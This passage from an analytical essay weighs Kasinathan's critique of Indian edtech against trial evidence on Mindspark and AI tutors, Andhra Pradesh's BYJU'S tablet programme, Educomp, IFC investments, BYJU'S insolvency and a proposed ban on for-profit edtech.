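Personalised learning software uses data on each pupil's activity to choose content for that pupil. Kasinathan criticises it for "learnification", a term he borrows from the media scholars José van Dijck and Thomas Poell. The software divides learning into short lessons, quizzes and scores, because those are what it can measure. Learning to argue with classmates or to take part in a democracy doesn't fit that format.

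Teachers also lose, he says, because the app selects the content and assesses the answers. He quotes a BYJU'S sales pitch: "You don't even need school or teachers." Kasinathan and Ganapathy add that edtech presenters often read from scripts, and that companies care more about presenters' looks and voices than their qualifications.

Kasinathan and Dasarathy accept that such software might raise test scores, but say it would still neglect the rest of a child's development. Trials that measure only scores can't test that claim, but they can show whether the software teaches what it is meant to teach, which matters a lot in schools where many pupils can't do basic arithmetic.

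The best-known Indian trial tested Mindspark, a commercial program that adjusts its questions to each pupil's level. In *Disrupting Education?*, Muralidharan, Singh and Ganimian (2019) recruited 619 pupils from government schools in Delhi and allocated free places at after-school Mindspark centres by lottery. After four and a half months, lottery winners were ahead of the others by 0.37 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.23 in Hindi, which are large gains for such a short time. The average grade 6 pupil had started about two and a half grades behind in mathematics, so the software could go back to material the teacher had covered long before.

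Students at the centres spent half of each 90-minute session on the computer and half in a small group with a teaching assistant. The researchers credit the software with most of the gain, partly because small-group tutoring without it had achieved little elsewhere in Delhi. However, they tested the centres only as an addition to school.

Later trials tested Mindspark in government schools. Muralidharan and Singh found gains of about 0.2 standard deviations in mathematics and Hindi after roughly 18 months. Andreas de Barros and Alejandro Ganimian tested the effect of personalisation with about 1,500 pupils in grades 6 to 8 in Rajasthan. All the pupils used the software, but some got exercises at their own level and the rest got exercises for their grade. On average, personalisation made no difference, but the weakest pupils gained about 0.22 standard deviations from it.

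So personalised software can teach basic skills, especially to children who have fallen behind in ordinary lessons. This counts against Kasinathan's more sweeping claims, because these are the poor children he is most concerned about and a private company made the program. But the trials are not evidence that BYJU'S works. The IFC told Kasinathan and Ganapathy that 80 per cent of surveyed BYJU'S customers reported better academic results, but the data aren't public, and a survey of paying customers is much weaker evidence than a randomised trial.

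### AI tutors since 2024

In August 2024 Kasinathan wrote that no AI can match "a capable and caring teacher", arguing that algorithms only process the past to make predictions. He supported this with a 2011 essay by the computer scientist Kentaro Toyama, more than a decade older than ChatGPT. Current AI models can explain school mathematics well and answer a pupil's follow-up questions, so his claim now depends on the word "caring". He also compares AI with a good teacher, whom many children don't have.

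The evidence on AI tutoring is mixed. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone et al., 2025) evaluated a six-week after-school programme in Nigeria in which secondary pupils practised English with a chatbot, with guidance from teachers. Pupils who had the chance to attend scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than the comparison group on a test of English, digital skills and knowledge of AI. The comparison group had no extra lessons, so some of that gain may have come from the additional teaching time.

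In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly a thousand high school pupils in Turkey different kinds of help with mathematics. Pupils with an ordinary chatbot solved 48 per cent more practice problems correctly than pupils without one, but did 17 per cent worse on an exam after losing access to it. A version that gave hints designed by teachers largely avoided the harm but didn't raise exam scores.

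Both results fit Kasinathan's more moderate proposal better than his claim about what AI can never do. He suggests that AI could analyse pupils' errors while the teacher decides what to do about them. The chatbot had a larger role in the Nigerian programme, since pupils talked to it directly, but a teacher was still in the room.

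## What happens to government schools that rely on edtech firms, and what did the downturn show?

A state that has built a company's lessons into its textbooks will find it harder to stop using them than a parent who regrets buying an app, and Kasinathan thinks it gets harder every year. Andhra Pradesh, a state in south-eastern India, signed an agreement of this kind with BYJU'S about two years before the company entered insolvency.

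### How a school system could lose its own abilities

Kasinathan regards content, teaching method and assessment as the core work of a school. If a state hands all of this to a company, its teachers get less practice at planning lessons and setting tests, and its officials become less able to judge whether the company does that work well. He calls this hollowing out and expects it to happen slowly. A contract can therefore look harmless at first, while the state can still do the work itself.

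Vendor lock-in, dependence on one supplier because switching is costly or impossible, then makes the loss hard to reverse. Only the owner of proprietary software can maintain it. Kasinathan gives the example of Windows XP, which Microsoft stopped supporting. Thousands of desktop computers could not run the later versions, so institutions had to buy new machines.

Indian states were outsourcing school technology long before BYJU'S. Many hired companies to build, own and run computer labs, then hand them over when the contract ended. Kasinathan and Ganapathy say this model failed everywhere in India. Teachers didn't make the labs part of their teaching, and a fixed price gave the company no reason to pay for upgrades. In Chhattisgarh, a media company won a 2018 contract for computer teaching in 1,200 schools. Kasinathan and Ganapathy say no school got the programme as proposed, and that sources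 in the education department alleged the state had still paid 4.5 billion of the contract's 7.5 billion rupees.

If true, that is a scandal, but it is weak evidence of hollowing out, because the schools seem to have paid for something they never received rather than lost an ability they once had.

Kasinathan and Ganapathy have better evidence that governments rely on companies for advice. In 2008 the national government put employees of Intel, Microsoft and the Indian training company NIIT on the committee drafting its policy for technology in schools. Educators protested until the government dropped the arrangement. Maharashtra later set up a forum on education technology and filled it almost entirely with edtech employees. When governments depend on vendors for this advice, the vendors will probably recommend their own products.

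### Andhra Pradesh and BYJU'S

Kasinathan's 2024 paper dates the Andhra Pradesh agreement to 2023, but officials signed it on 16 June 2022, according to *Andhra Pradesh Education Department signs MoU with Byju's for digital content*, which The Free Press Journal published that evening.

The News Minute's *Andhra signs MoU with BYJU’S* reports that BYJU'S agreed to provide lessons for grades 4 to 10 in Andhra Pradesh and help draft the curriculum. Its content would also go into the textbooks. The state wanted all its pupils to be able to sit the national CBSE board's class 10 exam by 2025. According to South First (2022), the education minister told reporters that the content would otherwise cost 24,000 rupees a year and that poor children would now get it free.

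The state had to buy the tablets, and it planned to spend 5 billion rupees on them for 470,000 pupils in class 8. In December 2022 it began handing out 518,740 tablets, including 59,176 for teachers. The News Minute put the cost at 7.78 billion rupees, and the opposition alleged fraud. Telangana Today's *Andhra Pradesh to distribute 4.35 lakh tabs among Class 8 students* (2023) puts that round at 6.66 billion rupees and a second round of 435,000 tablets at 6.38 billion. Even on the lower figure for the first round, the state committed 13 billion rupees to tablets in 18 months.

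In August 2022 the National Coalition on the Education Emergency, which Kasinathan had helped to found, published *In using Technology in Education, ‘due diligence’ is essential*, an appeal to the state government. The coalition wrote as if the agreement were still to be signed, two months after the signing. It asked the government to:

- publish the agreement
- appoint academics, including specialists in education finance, to study the content, the teaching methods and the cost
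- compare the tablets with other uses of the money, such as repairing schools
- limit data collection to what pupils and teachers need, under a legally binding privacy agreement

These are modest requests for a contract covering millions of children, and people can support them without sharing Kasinathan's view of capitalism. But the coalition went too far in saying there was "no evidence" that such tools had supported meaningful education, because the encouraging first trial of Mindspark had been published three years earlier. The coalition could fairly have said that BYJU'S had no comparable evidence.

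The coalition also warned that the software would turn the teacher into an "appendage of the tool". Kasinathan has since complained that an Indian state, which he doesn't name, let a big technology vendor supply content directly to schools and bypass the teachers. That description partly fits Andhra Pradesh. BYJU'S says it gave free licences to 200,000 government teachers, so the programme included them, but using a company's lessons doesn't give teachers the right to rewrite them. In September 2023 a leader of the ruling party said that BYJU'S tablets and Google Search were more resourceful than teachers.

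Andhra Pradesh changed government in 2024. That October, its education secretary said the state would buy no more tablets with BYJU'S content, according to The News Minute's *Andhra Pradesh government will not be procuring any more Byju’s tablets*. He said the state was redesigning its teaching and would use computer labs with personalised learning software. He didn't give BYJU'S insolvency as the reason, and he said the state had no plan to replace BYJU'S with another edtech company.

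So the plan changed, and schools were left with several hundred thousand tablets. It is unclear whether the lessons already loaded on them still work. If they do, these pupils were better off than the paying families who lost their lessons when the main app stopped working.

The state ended its purchases after little more than two years and still had its own schools and teachers, which does not look like strong lock-in. Kasinathan could fairly reply that two years is too short for hollowing out, and that BYJU'S failed before it could become indispensable. Testing his argument properly would require studying a state that had used one vendor for about ten years, to see whether its own staff could still write a curriculum and set examinations.

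Andhra Pradesh took a risk by tying a large purchase to a company whose accounts were already late, and an election then ended the programme. An election can also end a public programme, but a state that owns its content, as Kerala does, can keep using that material.

### Educomp and the two ways to fail

The coalition's appeal mentioned Educomp, an Indian company that had made similar promises a decade earlier. Educomp sold "smart classes", a package of hardware and digital lessons, and ran computer programmes in government schools. Kasinathan and Ganapathy describe its history in "Digital Dollar?".

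Educomp listed on the stock market in 2006 at 125 rupees a share, and its share price reached 1,130 rupees in January 2008. By 2012 it had revenue of about 10 billion rupees and more than 25 offices around the world. It had also spent over 100 million dollars on stakes in companies running schools and tutorials. It then had trouble repaying a foreign loan and raised 155 million dollars, two-thirds of which went towards that debt. In 2017 its auditor could not confirm that its accounts gave a true and fair view, and its main company entered insolvency. In 2020 India's Central Bureau of Investigation opened a case alleging that the company and its directors had cheated banks of 19.6 billion rupees.

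Kasinathan and Ganapathy infer from this that venture-funded firms face two possible outcomes, both harmful to the public. A firm that wins the race for market share becomes a monopoly, or one of a few dominant firms, and raises its prices, while a firm that loses destroys wealth and jobs.

Educomp is an odd example of this model. It had been publicly listed for six years before its 2012 rescue, and debt and aggressive expansion seem to have caused its failure. Venture capital plays little part in Kasinathan and Ganapathy's account. The case is better evidence that an edtech company can grow quickly on other people's money without earning enough to repay it.

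In 2022, before BYJU'S defaulted on its debt, they also published two observations that look sound now. They wrote that the rush for market share encourages pricing and sales practices that can threaten a firm's own survival. They also warned that technology companies often leave enormous power with one "visionary leader", which makes the companies hard to govern.

### The International Finance Corporation's money

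The IFC invested in both Educomp and BYJU'S. In July 2012 it put 55 million dollars into Educomp, 40 million of it as a loan. It sold its stake in 2015, two years before Educomp's insolvency. Its later investment in BYJU'S was much smaller.

Kasinathan and Ganapathy's main complaint is that nobody outside the IFC can tell what children gained. The IFC had tracked measures such as teachers' qualifications for some older projects, but for BYJU'S it tracked things like faster transactions and product variety, so a project could count as a success even if pupils learned nothing. The IFC also relied partly on companies' own reports of social risks, and it seemed to treat the existence of a policy as evidence that the company followed it.

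The IFC replied that it could not publish full results because they normally contain commercially sensitive data. It said it gathers evidence on learning from outside assessments, company assessments and surveys, and checks how companies protect children's data. It also said BYJU'S had improved its system so that people could complain anonymously. It agreed with its critics that edtech should never replace a robust national education system.

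Commercial secrecy is a reasonable argument for an ordinary investor, but it is less convincing from the IFC, a public institution that justifies its investments by their benefits to poor children. The IFC could have published average test results without revealing much about a company's business.

The International Finance Corporation's (IFC) policy on schools makes its edtech investments harder to defend. In April 2020 it stopped investing in for-profit primary and secondary schools, and in June 2022 it said it would not start again. Its reasons included weak financial results and the risk of worsening inequality and harming government schools. But it planned to keep supporting education technology for the same age group. Kasinathan and Ganapathy think some of the same objections apply to edtech, and they want the IFC to avoid firms that take venture capital. The objection about inequality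 does apply to both, though an after-school app doesn't take pupils out of government schools as a private school does.

### The money runs out

Worldwide investment in edtech fell from 16.7 billion dollars in 2021 to under 3 billion in 2025. BYJU'S took out a loan of 1.2 billion dollars in November 2021, just before the fall, and defaulted in June 2023 after missing an interest payment of 40 million, according to Prokerala's *MEMG, Byju's, GLAS settle Aakash dispute after NCLT approval* (2026). In July 2024 an insolvency tribunal opened proceedings against BYJU'S after the Indian cricket board, whose team had worn the company's name, claimed 1.58 billion rupees in unpaid debts.

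The insolvency was still going on in December 2026. On 28 September the tribunal approved a settlement over Aakash, a chain of coaching centres that BYJU'S had bought. Joshi reports in *Manipal Group, Think & Learn and GLAS Trust settle Aakash dispute* that more than 99 per cent of the votes on the creditors' committee were in favour. The Manipal Education and Medical Group now holds about 58 per cent of Aakash.

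Other assets are still in dispute. The Pioneer's *Tribunal Halts Byju’s asset sale as allegations mount against resolution professional* (2026) describes an auction in which goods allegedly worth 1.5 billion rupees sold for about 160 million. On 31 August the tribunal ordered the buyer to keep the goods as they were. The insolvency professional's side says the goods belonged to BYJU'S and that creditors had approved the sale.

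Some competitors did much better. Physics Wallah, which had also raised venture capital, listed on India's stock exchanges in November 2025. It grew out of a physics teacher's YouTube channel and sells relatively cheap exam courses online and in coaching centres.

Kasinathan writes little about the downturn in his main texts. In "Digital Dollar?" he and Ganapathy remark that the rise in profits at the height of the pandemic had "somewhat subsided". The 2024 paper, published a month after the insolvency proceedings began, still lists BYJU'S beside Google and Microsoft as a platform whose power comes from controlling software, content and data. He may have written that passage much earlier, since academic papers are often slow to appear.

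### Why did BYJU'S fall?

BYJU'S was already losing heavily while schools were shut, so their reopening can hardly be the main reason it failed. Reopening must still have hurt the company, because parents had less reason to pay for lessons on a phone once their children were back in classrooms. Kasinathan and Ganapathy cite a report from June 2022 that edtech firms were building physical centres across India to attract students.

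Interest rates also rose around the world in 2022, and investors became less willing to pay for years of losses. This explains the timing well, and why investment fell in so many countries at once, but it doesn't explain why BYJU'S was so dependent on new money or why it did so much worse than Physics Wallah.

Bad management explains that better. BYJU'S bought companies quickly, borrowed heavily and published its accounts very late, which hid its losses and let it put off difficult decisions.

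Kasinathan would probably say that bad management comes with the business model, because venture capital rewards founders for growing fast before they make a profit. There is some truth to this, since the sales targets and acquisitions both served growth, and investors kept paying for it. But Physics Wallah's listing shows that venture capital doesn't have to end this way. Most likely, the growth model made BYJU'S fragile, weak governance hid the damage, and costlier funding brought the company down. The reopening of schools made all of this worse.

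### Does the collapse confirm the critique?

The 2022 texts differ on what happens to government schools that rely on edtech firms. In the January article that IT for Change reprints, Kasinathan expected the edtech market to mature into an oligopoly whose platforms would dictate terms to everyone and extract "perennial and huge rents". That hasn't happened, and the largest firm went bust without gaining the hold over teachers and families that Uber has over drivers and passengers.

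"Digital Dollar?", later the same year, allowed for failure as well as monopoly. BYJU'S closely fits its description of a losing firm, with lost investments, unpaid lenders and customers who couldn't open what they had bought. But because the model allows for both outcomes, the firm's failure gives it only limited support. A venture-funded firm that survived at a reasonable size among competitors and treated its customers decently would count against the model. Physics Wallah may turn out to be such a firm, though a year on the stock market is too short to tell.

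The collapse of BYJU'S does little to settle the rest of the critique, because a company's finances don't show whether it misled parents or taught children well. It does weaken the case for relying on investors to check that a company is sound. The IFC, the lenders and the Andhra Pradesh government all trusted BYJU'S with money or pupils, and its $22 billion valuation probably reassured them.

### Should India ban for-profit edtech?

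Kasinathan's most radical demand is a ban on for-profit edtech. He and Ganapathy argue that such companies already conflict with Indian law, citing the *Unni Krishnan* judgment and a 2002 Supreme Court case, *TMA Pai*. As they describe the law, an educational institution may make a "reasonable" surplus but may not profiteer.

However, these rulings, as described, concern educational institutions, not tutoring apps. Coaching businesses in Kota also sell lessons on top of school and have operated openly for profit for decades. If the rulings covered everyone who sells lessons, those businesses would be illegal too. The argument is somewhat stronger for Andhra Pradesh, where BYJU'S was helping to write the curriculum for government schools, but the schools remained non-profit and the company was a supplier. A ban would almost certainly need a new law.

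In January 2022 the two national regulators for higher and technical education told universities and colleges not to outsource their programmes to edtech companies. Kasinathan called this only a starting point.

He takes China as his model for going further. He and Ganapathy write that China banned for-profit online tutoring in 2021 because it put pressure on families and made inequality worse. The coalition said in its appeal that China had banned all commercial edtech and all closed AI in education. The July 2021 rules were narrower than that, covering tutoring in school subjects, mainly for children in the nine years of compulsory schooling. Companies offering this tutoring had to become non-profit, could not raise money on the stock market and could not teach these subjects at weekends or in the holidays. Commercial companies could still sell other classes and learning devices, including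 devices with proprietary AI.

The rules quickly destroyed most of the legal tutoring industry. New Oriental, one of the largest companies, dismissed 60,000 people in 2021. But the entrance examinations remained as competitive as before, and many families hired private tutors illegally, often at higher prices. Richer parents could afford this more easily, so rules meant partly to reduce inequality may have increased it for some children.

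India would face the same problem. A ban on apps would not create more college places, so families would still want coaching. If physical coaching stayed legal, families would return to it, and a child in a village would have fewer options than a child near a coaching centre. A ban would also remove Mindspark, whose trials found benefits for children who had fallen behind.

More practically, Kasinathan and Ganapathy propose that before buying edtech, a state should publish a plan setting out the aims, costs and risks, discuss it with teachers and run a pilot. This would have given Andhra Pradesh a chance to find out whether the lessons worked before it bought half a million tablets. The proposal would not have protected the carpenter near Delhi from a loan he didn't want, because that is a matter for consumer law.
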